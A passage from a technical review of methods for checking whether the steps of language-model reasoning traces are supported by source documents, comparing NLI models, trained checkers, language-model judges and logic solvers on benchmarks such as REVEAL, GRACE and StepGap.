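The NLI model's verdict can be wrong for the step even when the program has found a relevant sentence. Sometimes the model mislabels the pair of sentences. At other times "neutral" is the right label for the pair, but something outside it grounds the step. The table gives an example of each common failure. The expected label is the one a careful reader of the whole document and trace would choose.

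| Premise | Step | Expected label | Likely wrong verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Bava directed *Rabid Dogs*. | The director of *Rabid Dogs* was born in Sanremo. | Entailment | Neutral | Another sentence gives the birthplace |
| Lorries that cannot use the bridge take the tunnel. | So lorries have taken the tunnel since 1987. | Entailment | Neutral | An earlier step gives the date of the lorry ban |
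| The bridge opened in 1932 and closed to lorries in 1987. | The ban came 55 years after the opening. | Entailment | Neutral | The model has to subtract |
| The ban may have saved the bridge. | The ban saved the bridge. | Neutral | Entailment | The step drops a hedge |
| Almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas. | All advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas. | Neutral or contradiction | Entailment | The step changes the quantifier |
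| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Neutral or contradiction | Entailment | The words match but the roles are reversed |
| He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Entailment | Neutral | "He" has lost its referent |
| The council closed the bridge to lorries after an inspection. | The council closed the bridge to lorries after an inspection found cracks. | Neutral | Entailment | Most of the step matches |
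| The council closed the bridge to lorries after an inspection. | Next, find out who led the inspection. | None | Neutral | The step asserts nothing |

### Steps that need several sentences

Giving the NLI model a whole document as the premise, so that it sees all the evidence for a multi-premise step, can produce a wrong verdict. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave a model a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support, and the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. In pilot experiments, they also found that NLI models failed on documents of 50 or more sentences, probably because the models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences.

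Their repair is to run the model on every pair of sentences. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985.

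One mistaken high probability can decide a column's score, so Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges and learns a weight for each range. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets of summaries, 5 points above earlier methods. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.)

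For reasoning traces, checking all pairs means that the right sentence is checked even when cosine similarity would have picked a different one. But it doesn't help with steps that need several premises, because each probability still comes from a single document sentence. The step about Sanremo would get a low value in every row. Checking all pairs also creates more chances to accept an unsupported step. If the NLI model wrongly returns "entailment" for 1% of pairs, independently, there is a 54% chance that at least one of 78 sentences will appear to support an invented step.

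Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, tested a more favourable case, in which the model receives the premises that the step cites. Their benchmark has 5,194 labelled steps, each with its premises and conclusion marked. They joined the premises of each step and used an NLI model to decide whether they entail the conclusion. The table compares a DeBERTa model trained for NLI with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, prompted with examples. Precision is the share of accepted steps that were valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that were accepted.

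| Steps | Valid | DeBERTa precision | DeBERTa recall | Llama 3 precision | Llama 3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, with negations added | 53% | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ProofWriter, with premises removed | 49% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FOLIO (varied logic problems), written by Llama 3 | 67% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| EntailmentBank, with negations added | 47% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

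DeBERTa accepted only 26% of the valid ProofWriter steps, even though it had all the premises. Most of these steps apply a simple rule, such as "Kind people are green. Bob is kind. So Bob is green." On EntailmentBank, where the deductions read more like ordinary science explanations, it accepted 87%. So supplying the missing sentences is not always enough, and the result depends heavily on the model and the kind of deduction.

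Llama 3 accepted more valid steps, but it also accepted steps with a missing premise. When the errors were missing premises, 22% of the steps it accepted were invalid, compared with 5% when the errors were negations. A model that readily accepts deductions may fill in a premise that the document doesn't contain, and a grounding check is supposed to catch steps that depend on such premises.

### Steps that follow from earlier steps

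MarODE's evidence check compares each step only with the source, so it has no access to conclusions from earlier in the trace. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, present a method that uses them:

1. A program splits each step into short claims by finding who did what to whom, then uses their position and the sentence structure to separate the conclusion from its premises.
2. An NLI model computes the probability that the premises, joined together, entail the conclusion.
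3. The NLI model also compares the conclusion with every input sentence and every earlier conclusion. The score is one minus the highest probability of contradiction.
4. For each of these two measures, the trace gets the score of its worst step.

In one of their examples, a step starts from the facts that the Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet, then concludes that both are planets. Both premises are in the source, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Comparing the premises with the conclusion exposes the error.

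Prasad and colleagues tested this on EntailmentBank chains with errors added to the intermediate conclusions. Somers' D was 0.89 for invented conclusions, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE metric. For negated conclusions, it was 0.88, compared with 0.82. Scores were much lower against human ratings of overall quality, at 0.36 on GSM8K (up from 0.28) and 0.22 on DROP (up from 0.20).

The entailment check depends on splitting each step correctly into premises and a conclusion. On the EntailmentBank development set, the entailment measure's correlation with invented conclusions was 0.71 with automatic splitting and 0.89 with the premises and conclusions recorded in the dataset. Splitting errors may partly explain why ReCEval did so badly in MarODE's tests, where Nandi and colleagues found correlations between −0.002 and 0.046 on damaged traces. The steps there are about political claims,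 and such steps often don't state a premise and a conclusion in the same sentence.

ReCEval's larger weakness as a grounding check is that it never tests whether a step's premises come from the source. For example, the deduction that Bava died in a city with a Polish embassy relies on the guess that Bava died in Rome. The premises entail the conclusion, and nothing in the references contradicts the conclusion, so the step should score well on both measures. The EntailmentBank test wouldn't reveal this problem, because its invented text was in the conclusions.

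Sadeddine and Suchanek do check the premises. They count a premise as grounded if it comes from the context or from the conclusion of an earlier step. This catches an invented premise when it first appears, but a wrong conclusion can still be used as evidence for later steps.

The paper's own illustration includes a false premise that counts as grounded. According to the context, a game in the Top List was either acclaimed by critics or sold a million copies, and *Legend of Zelda* is in the list but was not acclaimed. The trace contains the false conclusion that critics acclaimed the game, and the next step uses it as a premise. This premise contradicts the context but counts as grounded because it is the conclusion of an earlier step. The next step also relies on a made-up rule that acclaimed games sell a million copies, and so reaches the correct answer that *Legend of Zelda* sold a million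 copies.

A checker could try to stop errors from spreading by using a step as evidence only if that step has passed the check. False acceptances would still spread, and false rejections would start to spread too. Suppose five valid steps each depend on the one before, and the checker accepts each valid step with probability 0.87, DeBERTa's recall on EntailmentBank. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The checker could instead record which earlier steps each verdict depends on, so that a reader who finds a bad step can see which other verdicts to doubt.

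### Numbers and dates

An NLI model that cannot subtract may return "neutral" for the step about the 55 years, even when both dates are in the premise. It may also miss a conflict between dates. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) uses a passage about the *Ottawa Sun*, a newspaper that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired in 1988. The hypothesis is that the company acquired it "in the late nineties". The right label is contradiction, but a model may miss it because the two sentences share a subject and an event, and the hypothesis contains no year to compare with 1988.

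This example comes from Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers tried to make NLI models fail. *Lost in Inference* tested six Llama and Mistral models, and none scored above 70% on the dataset's hardest part. But these models were from 2023 and 2024 and had not been trained to follow instructions.

ReCEval doesn't reliably detect arithmetic errors either. In GSM8K traces, its correctness score had a correlation of 0.24 with these errors, compared with 0.44 for the best ROSCOE metric. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator to catch them.

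A calculator could confirm that 1987 − 1932 = 55, but not that these are the right numbers to subtract. If the source also gave 1950 as the year lorries first used the bridge, "Lorries used the bridge for 55 years" would be false even though the subtraction is correct.

### Word overlap, hedges and quantifiers

Some wrong verdicts come from shortcuts that NLI models learn in training. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced a test set called HANS to detect three of them:

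- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails anything made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

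Models tend to learn these shortcuts because they usually work. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 that go against it. Among those 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can keep the shortcut and still label these pairs correctly by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

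HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four got nearly all of the pairs right where the shortcut works, but in most cases they scored below 10% on the rest, where guessing would get 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

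Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT recognised 49% of the time that "The doctor resigned" doesn't follow, but it never recognised that "The lawyer danced" doesn't follow. The same mistake occurs when a reasoning step states a conditional or tentative claim as fact. In the table's example about genetic research, the statement without "almost" is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so the subsequence shortcut would accept it.

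A two-stage checker is especially vulnerable to these shortcuts. Sentences that share many words usually have high cosine similarity, so the first stage tends to select the pairs that a model relying on word overlap would label "entailment".

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still scores only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the pairs where the three shortcuts fail. The best training method that preserved the model's ability to recognise entailment raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, but the last two are still below chance.

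Popovič and Färber report an accuracy of 79.1% on HANS for DeBERTa-large, a smaller relative of MarODE's NLI model, compared with about 52% for ordinary BERT. If DeBERTa-large also gets nearly all of the easy half right, it gets about 58% of the hard half right. It would then accept about two in five of the misleading pairs, whereas the models tested in 2019 accepted nearly all of them.

The larger models in *Lost in Inference* did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt and much better with a few. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to be less accurate at inference on datasets with less overlap between premise and hypothesis. This is only a correlation, and the datasets differed in other ways, including sentence length.

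Some apparent errors are disagreements about the label. *Lost in Inference* manually reviews 40 MultiNLI predictions that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested, and finds that all the pairs involved some ambiguity or interpretation. Some hedged steps may also lack a single correct label. For example, readers may differ on whether "The inspectors believe the bridge is unsafe" supports "The bridge is unsafe."

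### Verdicts from the claim alone

A model can also reach a verdict without using the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to predict FEVER verdicts from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same verdict.

A model can often predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone. FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by negating it, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of those of "failed to" in the training claims were in refuted ones. Knowledge of the world seems to matter less than wording, because a simpler model whose word embeddings started out random, and so contained no such knowledge, still reached 54.1% accuracy.

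To remove these clues, Schuster and colleagues took a sample of claims with their evidence and wrote a second claim and piece of evidence for each. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" has evidence that calls him English. The new claim and its evidence both call him American. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives two supported pairs and two refuted ones. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model can't predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

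The accuracy of the system by Nie and colleagues fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Guessing would get 50%. Two people who labelled a sample of the pairs agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time.

Giving more weight to training examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not", raised BERT's score to 61.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) used a claim-only model to help identify examples the main model should learn less from, which improved accuracy by up to 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting score as 66.25%, still well below the scores on ordinary FEVER claims.

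Using a stronger model doesn't remove the clues in the claims. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% from FEVER claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. It used the evidence well, but the claims were just as revealing as before.

These results are from 2019 and 2020 and concern models trained on FEVER. MarODE's NLI model was trained on MultiNLI, but McCoy and colleagues note that "not" is also common in the contradictions in standard NLI training sets. Careful traces often contain steps such as "The article does not name the inspector." A model that associates "not" with contradiction may penalise such a step even when it accurately states what the evidence leaves out.

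A more recent example suggests that models can also rely on world knowledge. Sadeddine and Suchanek's program VANESSA translates steps into logic and uses an NLI model to compare short sentences. It accepted the invalid argument that all professional tennis players are athletes and Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The NLI model had classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing the conclusion, probably because the conclusion is true.

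A simple test for both problems is to run the NLI model again with an unrelated sentence as the premise. If the probability of entailment or contradiction hardly changes, the verdict doesn't depend on the evidence.

### Pronouns without their referents

Splitting a document into sentences can separate a pronoun from the name it stands for. The *Ottawa Sun* passage names the newspaper in its first sentence, but its third begins "It was first published in 1983." Taken alone, the third sentence doesn't entail "The *Ottawa Sun* first appeared in 1983", because "it" could be any publication.

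FEVER also includes such pairs. The Lakers evidence in the table is one of Schuster and colleagues' examples, and its annotated verdict depends on "he" being Magic Johnson. A model trained on pairs like this may learn to treat a pronoun as referring to the subject of the claim. The model would then give the right verdict here, but it would also accept the same sentence as evidence about any other player.

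VANESSA replaces pronouns with names before it compares sentences, which can introduce errors. In the *Ottawa Sun* passage, the nearest name before "It was first published in 1983" is Sun Media. If VANESSA replaced "It" with that name, the evidence would wrongly support "Sun Media was first published in 1983" and no longer support the correct step about the newspaper. Sadeddine and Suchanek don't report how much replacing pronouns improves the results by itself.

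Popovič and Färber's model, JEDI, reads the whole premise together with the hypothesis, marks the stretches of text that contain separate facts, and labels each stretch as entailing, contradicting or neutral. It doesn't rewrite the text, so any pronoun stays in place, and the model can use an earlier sentence to identify what the pronoun refers to. The checker must still supply the surrounding text instead of a single sentence.

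### Steps that make several claims

A step may combine a supported claim with an invented one. In the table's example, the evidence supports the closure and the inspection but doesn't mention cracks. An NLI model gives one verdict for the whole step, so the supported part may lead it to label the step as entailed despite the invented claim.

In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) instruct a language model to split a claim into smaller ones, look for evidence for or against each, and label each as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The whole claim counts as supported only if the model finds every part entailed. They tested the method on sentences from search-engine answers, long answers to questions and summaries of dialogue.

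For four reasoning models, which had been trained to work through problems before answering, the instructions raised average accuracy by 3.76 points. The gain for four standard models was about half as large. Eliav and colleagues also added the instructions one at a time and tested all eight models on 100 examples from each dataset:

| Instructions | Search answers | Long answers | Summaries | Mean |
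|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim directly | 71.00% | 82.62% | 68.75% | 74.12% |
| Split the claim | 71.12% | 80.50% | 68.25% | 73.29% |
| Also separate neutral from contradiction | 73.12% | 79.50% | 72.25% | 74.96% |
| Also find evidence for each part | 74.50% | 83.12% | 71.62% | 76.41% |

Splitting claims into smaller ones slightly lowered mean accuracy on its own. Separating neutral from contradiction then raised it by 1.7 points, and requiring the model to find evidence added another 1.5. In a manual review of two reasoning models, the full instructions raised the share of smaller claims with correctly identified evidence from about 70% to 97% or 98%.

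Splitting a multi-premise step helps only if each part can be checked on its own. "The bridge opened in 1932 and Varga led the inspection" becomes two claims, each with its own evidence sentence. "The director of *Rabid Dogs* was born in Sanremo" can't be split this way, because checking the birthplace requires knowing who the director was.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose part of its meaning. "The council closed the bridge because Varga led the inspection" might become one claim about the closure and one about Varga. The evidence supports both claims, but not the causal link between them. In the manual review, 5% to 8% of the claims lost some content, though the models omitted slightly more when they judged claims without these instructions.

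The method also uses many more tokens, and it lowered the accuracy of all four standard models on the full set of summaries by up to 7.2 points.

### Steps that assert nothing

Traces often contain plans ("Next, find out who led the inspection") and questions ("Who led the inspection?"). Under the GRACE definition, a step is grounded if the references support every claim it introduces, so a step that introduces no claims is grounded by default. An NLI model has no label for a step without claims and will usually return "neutral".

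How much plans lower the score depends on the formula. Suppose a trace has four steps copied from the source and two plans. Each copied step has an entailment probability of 0.98 and a MarODE score of 0.99, and each plan has a neutral probability of 1. MarODE's formula with weights of 0.5 gives each plan 0.5, which lowers the mean from 0.99 to 0.83. A formula that counts only entailment gives each plan 0, which lowers the mean from 0.98 to 0.65. A model that writes out its plans would therefore score worse than one that makes the same claims without writing plans.

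The program could remove plans and questions before scoring, but some of them contain claims. "Why did Varga order the lorry ban?" implies that Varga ordered it, which isn't stated in the evidence. If the program discards the question, it never checks that claim, and a later step may rely on it as fact.

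## Do trained checkers and language-model judges do better?

Trained checkers and language-model judges usually do better, but their advantage depends on the steps being checked. An off-the-shelf NLI model is about as good as much larger models at deciding whether a paragraph supports a simple factual claim. It does worse on steps that combine several sentences or follow from earlier steps. One alternative is a small model trained to check text against documents. Another is a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to judge whether the evidence supports a step.

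### Plain NLI on REVEAL

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, an early benchmark with labels on individual steps. Its main set has 3,360 steps from 1,002 traces by three language models. The models answered questions from memory, and the researchers then retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs for each factual step. Annotators labelled whether a paragraph fully supports the step, partly supports it, contradicts it or does none of these. For steps that draw an inference, they labelled whether the inference follows from the question and the earlier steps.

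Because the models never saw the paragraphs, an unsupported step in REVEAL may still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were correct. For 13 of these, the paragraph was relevant, but confirming the step took further reasoning or background knowledge.

The table compares an NLI model with three prompted language models. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

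| Checker | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | Valid inference or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on NLI data (11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at recognising support, although Flan-PaLM is about fifty times larger. The NLI model was much weaker at separating contradictions from missing support, perhaps because it returns only one score, for entailment. It was hardly better on inferences than a program that always answers "valid", which would score 44.4 because 80% of the inferences are valid. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that NLI training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to complex logic.

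They also found that judging each step separately works better than judging a whole trace at once. PaLM 2-L scored 61.9 when it judged whether a whole trace was correct, and 76.4 when a program combined its judgments of the individual steps.

### MiniCheck's training data

If NLI models fail on multi-premise steps because they learn from pairs of single sentences, different training data might help. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, tested this idea with examples that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped to write:

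1. Split a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. Write a document that includes all of these sentences.
4. Write another version of the document that leaves out one sentence, and keep it as an unsupported example if the fact no longer follows.

The claim that the director of *Rabid Dogs* was born in Sanremo would need two supporting sentences, one saying that Bava directed the film and one saying that he was born in Sanremo. If either is removed, the correct label changes to "unsupported". Examples like these teach a model to notice a missing premise, which Llama 3 often failed to do in Sadeddine and Suchanek's tests.

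Another procedure starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time and checks which facts from a summary still follow from the remaining text. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI for the best model, MiniCheck-FT5.

They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets, including REVEAL and WiCE. The table shows balanced accuracy and the cost of checking all 13,000 test claims at 2024 prices.

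| Checker | Average | REVEAL | WiCE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on NLI data (11 billion parameters) | 61.0 | 87.2 | 55.3 | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5 trained on Adversarial NLI (770 million) | 61.4 | 77.5 | 67.0 | $0.24 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9 | 85.3 | 62.8 | $0.85 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million) | 74.7 | 86.2 | 72.2 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 87.8 | 80.4 | $107 |

The two Flan-T5 models have the same size and architecture, so the 13-point difference between their averages comes from the training data. MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But the large NLI model did slightly better than MiniCheck-FT5 on REVEAL, the only one of the ten datasets made of reasoning steps. On REVEAL, Tang and colleagues tested whether documents support a step, not whether an inference is valid.

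Two common fixes lowered MiniCheck-FT5's average. Splitting claims into smaller ones reduced it by 1.4 points, and having GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense out of context reduced it by 0.6.

The benchmark may also be too easy to show how a checker handles deductions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 of the examples. In most cases, the model reasoned by finding a passage that matched the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much less common overall, though about half the examples in one of the news datasets needed it. Rao and Callison-Burch discarded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, which may have included many of the harder ones.

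A larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, rejected the claim "Water boils at 100C" when the document gave the temperature as 212F. On claims from maths problems, it performed close to chance. A trained checker that reads the whole document could therefore still misjudge a step such as "Lorries used the bridge for 55 years".

### Language-model judges on GRACE

Pham and colleagues designed the GRACE test set to be difficult for language-model judges. They had three open models judge 160,000 traces and selected test traces on which the models disagreed. Two human annotators independently labelled each of the 2,044 steps in 437 of these traces, and another settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for whether a step is grounded and 0.75 for the type of error.

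The error types come from real failures. A language model wrote free-form criticisms of more than 30,000 steps, a program grouped similar criticisms, and the researchers merged the 138 groups into eight types. They reached the same eight when they repeated the process with a model from a different family. Four types apply to questions about documents and four to logic problems:

| Task | Error | Example |
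|---|---|---|
| Documents | Groundedness violation | A guess that Mario Bava died in Rome |
| Documents | Contradiction | The Russians won at Borodino, when the source has the French winning |
| Documents | Confusion | Finland's term for a type of college is "hogeschool", which is actually the Dutch term in the source |
| Documents | Evidence neglect | The references don't mention when the Circus Maximus was built, although one of them does |
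| Logic | Reversed reasoning | A group needs an inability to unite, when the source requires unity |
| Logic | Wrong argument reading | Napoleon belonged to an alliance that was really fighting against him |
| Logic | Rule violation | Berto goes to Canada, which the puzzle rules out |
| Logic | Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics become "every" advance |

Each judge received the references, the question, the whole trace and definitions of the relevant error types. Pham and colleagues report F1 for finding ungrounded steps and macro-F1 for naming the error type, averaged over four source datasets.

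| Judge | Finding ungrounded steps | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 71.2 | 61.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model probably did worse than a program that flagged every step as ungrounded. Such a program would average an F1 of about 55, given how common ungrounded steps are in each dataset, if F1 treats them as the class to detect. Fine-tuning on 6,915 other traces, labelled by agreement between language models, made the small model competitive with much larger ones. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since this test, so its top scores are probably out of date.

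The judges' scores also depended on the prompt. Gemma-4-31B's score for finding ungrounded steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8 when the prompt left out the definitions of error types. It fell to 67.3 when the prompt kept the definitions but had the model judge one step at a time. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better judging one step at a time, so no single prompt format was best for both models.

The rates in the test set are not typical, because the researchers selected traces on which three judge models disagreed. Annotators marked 44% to 49% of steps in the document datasets as ungrounded, but the rate in ordinary traces could be quite different. In the test set, 49.5% of traces with an ungrounded step still reached the right answer, and that rate could also differ in ordinary traces. Two of the three models were also among the judges tested, and they may do better on ordinary traces, since at least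 one of the three was wrong on each case in the test set.

No published study appears to have run cosine similarity followed by NLI on GRACE. Pham and colleagues tested only language models. Judging from the error types, the simpler method should catch many direct contradictions, such as the one about Borodino. The step about "hogeschool" is harder because it is a misreading of a sentence and shares many of its words. Evidence neglect is harder still, because the step is a claim about what the documents omit, and testing it requires searching all of them. The NLI model would probably label the guess about Bava "neutral", as it does many valid deductions.

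### StepGap's mixed approach

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, use a language model to choose the evidence and an NLI model to test it. Their checker is designed for models that alternate between reasoning and searching. It takes each step through up to five stages and stops when it reaches a verdict:

1. A language model checks whether the step is about the entity and relation that the question requires. If it isn't, the label is "contradicted claim".
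2. If the step asserts that the evidence can't settle something, the language model checks whether this is true. A false assertion is also a "contradicted claim", while a true one passes.
3. The language model checks whether the retrieved page is about the right entity. If it isn't, the label is "irrelevant evidence". Otherwise, the model looks for a relevant quote of 5 to 20 words.
4. An NLI model takes the quote as the premise and the step as the hypothesis. Entailment passes, contradiction gives "contradicted claim", and neutral gives "missing bridge", meaning that a link in the argument is missing.
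5. If a final answer has no quote, the NLI model tries relevant passages from earlier searches one at a time. If none entails the answer, the label is "irrelevant evidence".

Each label has a matching repair. The model should retract the claim if it is contradicted, search again if the evidence is irrelevant, and look for the connecting fact if a bridge is missing.

Stages 3 and 4 resemble MarODE's evidence check, with a language model in place of cosine similarity. One advantage is that the language model can return no quote when none is relevant, whereas some sentence always has the highest cosine. But StepGap passes any intermediate step that has no quote. An invented step about cracks in the bridge's piers could therefore pass if the page was about the right bridge but never mentioned its condition.

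Steps that combine several premises also remain a problem, because the NLI model receives only one short quote. A sound deduction such as the one about the 55 years could therefore get the label "missing bridge". Ji and colleagues found such false alarms on questions that compare two things, such as which of two people died later.

*StepGap*'s human-labelled test set has 181 steps from answers to 82 questions. Two annotators agreed moderately on which steps had a gap (kappa 0.70), and 59% of the steps had one. The last row of this table shows calculated results for a checker that flags every step.

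| Checker | Step F1 (95% interval) | Precision | Recall | Question F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGap (GPT-4.1-mini and NLI) | 72.0 (65.6–77.8) | 71.0 | 73.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini at every stage | 70.1 (63.5–76.2) | 69.2 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5-mini at every stage | 69.2 (63.0–75.1) | 57.2 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| MiniCheck | 67.3 (58.3–73.2) | 61.2 | 72.1 | 90.4 |
| NLI alone | 61.7 (54.3–68.2) | 63.3 | 53.5 | 75.2 |
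| Flag every step | 74 | 59 | 100 | 91.4 |

StepGap's lead over GPT-4.1-mini alone is well within the margin of error. NLI alone is the closest direct test of plain entailment on the steps of a model that reasons from documents. Its F1 is printed as 61.7, but its precision and recall give 58.0. Either value would be the lowest F1 in the table.

No checker beats flagging every step on step F1, because gaps are so common in this test set. Balanced accuracy is a better measure here, since flagging every step scores only 50%. However, some of the published balanced accuracies seem to be wrong. The paper lists 44.4% for GPT-4.1-mini at every stage, which is worse than guessing. But 69.2% of the steps it flagged had a gap, compared with 59% of all steps, so its balanced accuracy should be above 50%. Recalculating from precision, recall and the 59% rate gives about 65% for StepGap, 63% for GPT-4.1-mini,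 54% for NLI alone and 53% for MiniCheck. The last two, which don't use a general language model, are barely better than chance.

The test is somewhat unfair to these methods. The annotators counted a step as a gap if it pursued the wrong relation, even if the documents supported it. A checker given only the evidence and the step can't detect that error. When used alone, NLI also received all the evidence as one premise, a format that Laban and colleagues found unreliable. Selecting a sentence by cosine similarity first might have helped, but Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

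Question-level F1 is also misleading because it counts a success whenever a checker flags at least one step in a trace with a wrong answer. In this test, 69 of the 82 answers were wrong. A checker that flags every step catches all 69 and raises only 13 false alarms, so its precision is 69/82, or 84%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 91.4. GPT-5-mini got the same F1 by flagging 88% of all steps. MiniCheck's 90.4 is therefore not evidence that it is better than StepGap at finding the faulty step.

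Ji and colleagues argue that StepGap's advantage comes from its parts working together. Its F1 falls to 63.5 without the first stage and to 67.6 without the last. In the version that uses only GPT-4.1-mini, removing parts raised F1 in three of four cases. They interpret these gains as errors cancelling out, but the gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points, too small to mean much with 181 steps.

GPT-4.1-mini and the NLI model disagreed on a question about how many passengers the airline in Whitehorse, Canada, handled in 2012. The quote gave 294,000 for the airport terminal. GPT-4.1-mini called this a contradiction because a terminal isn't an airline, but the NLI model accepted it. Ji and colleagues side with the NLI model because only one commercial airline operates from the terminal. That fact isn't in the quote, though, so the step might count as ungrounded under GRACE's stricter definition.

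### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver can test a multi-premise deduction exactly if the text is first translated into formulas. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate the text and a solver called Z3 to check whether each step follows from what the trace has already established. If a step neither follows from nor contradicts earlier statements, the language model proposes extra premises from the documents or from common sense, and the solver checks again. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, still doesn't follow, or can't be translated.

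For the step about the 55 years, VeriCoT would have to state the premise that lorries used the bridge from the start. A reader could then decide whether to accept that premise, which isn't possible with only an NLI score or a bare verdict.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, VeriCoT passed only 45.2% of traces on ProofWriter, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. On ProofWriter, 94.1% of passing traces had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces. The corresponding figures were 84.3% and 81.4% on the biomedical questions, and 87.0% and 80.0% on tax law. A pass is therefore informative on ProofWriter but adds little on the biomedical questions. A failure is weak evidence of a mistake, since most of the tax law traces that failed had the right answer.

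These figures measure the final answer, so they don't show how often VeriCoT judges a step correctly. The solver's guarantee also covers only the formulas. If the language model mistranslates a sentence or invents a premise, the proof can be valid even though the step is ungrounded. Feng and colleagues use another language model to screen the premises, which brings back some of the uncertainty the solver was supposed to remove.

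*VeryTrace* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining fixed checks with language-model audits. It improved results on maths, planning and family-relationship problems, but the paper describes the computation required as a barrier to wider use.

### Cost, repeatability and showing the evidence

The table compares the methods and lists their costs per 1,000 checks. The costs come from experiments that used different texts and prices, so only large cost differences are meaningful.

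| Method | Accuracy on reasoning steps | Cost | Repeatable? | Shows its evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, then NLI | Untested on GRACE and on StepGap's steps | Probably a few cents | Yes | Yes, one sentence |
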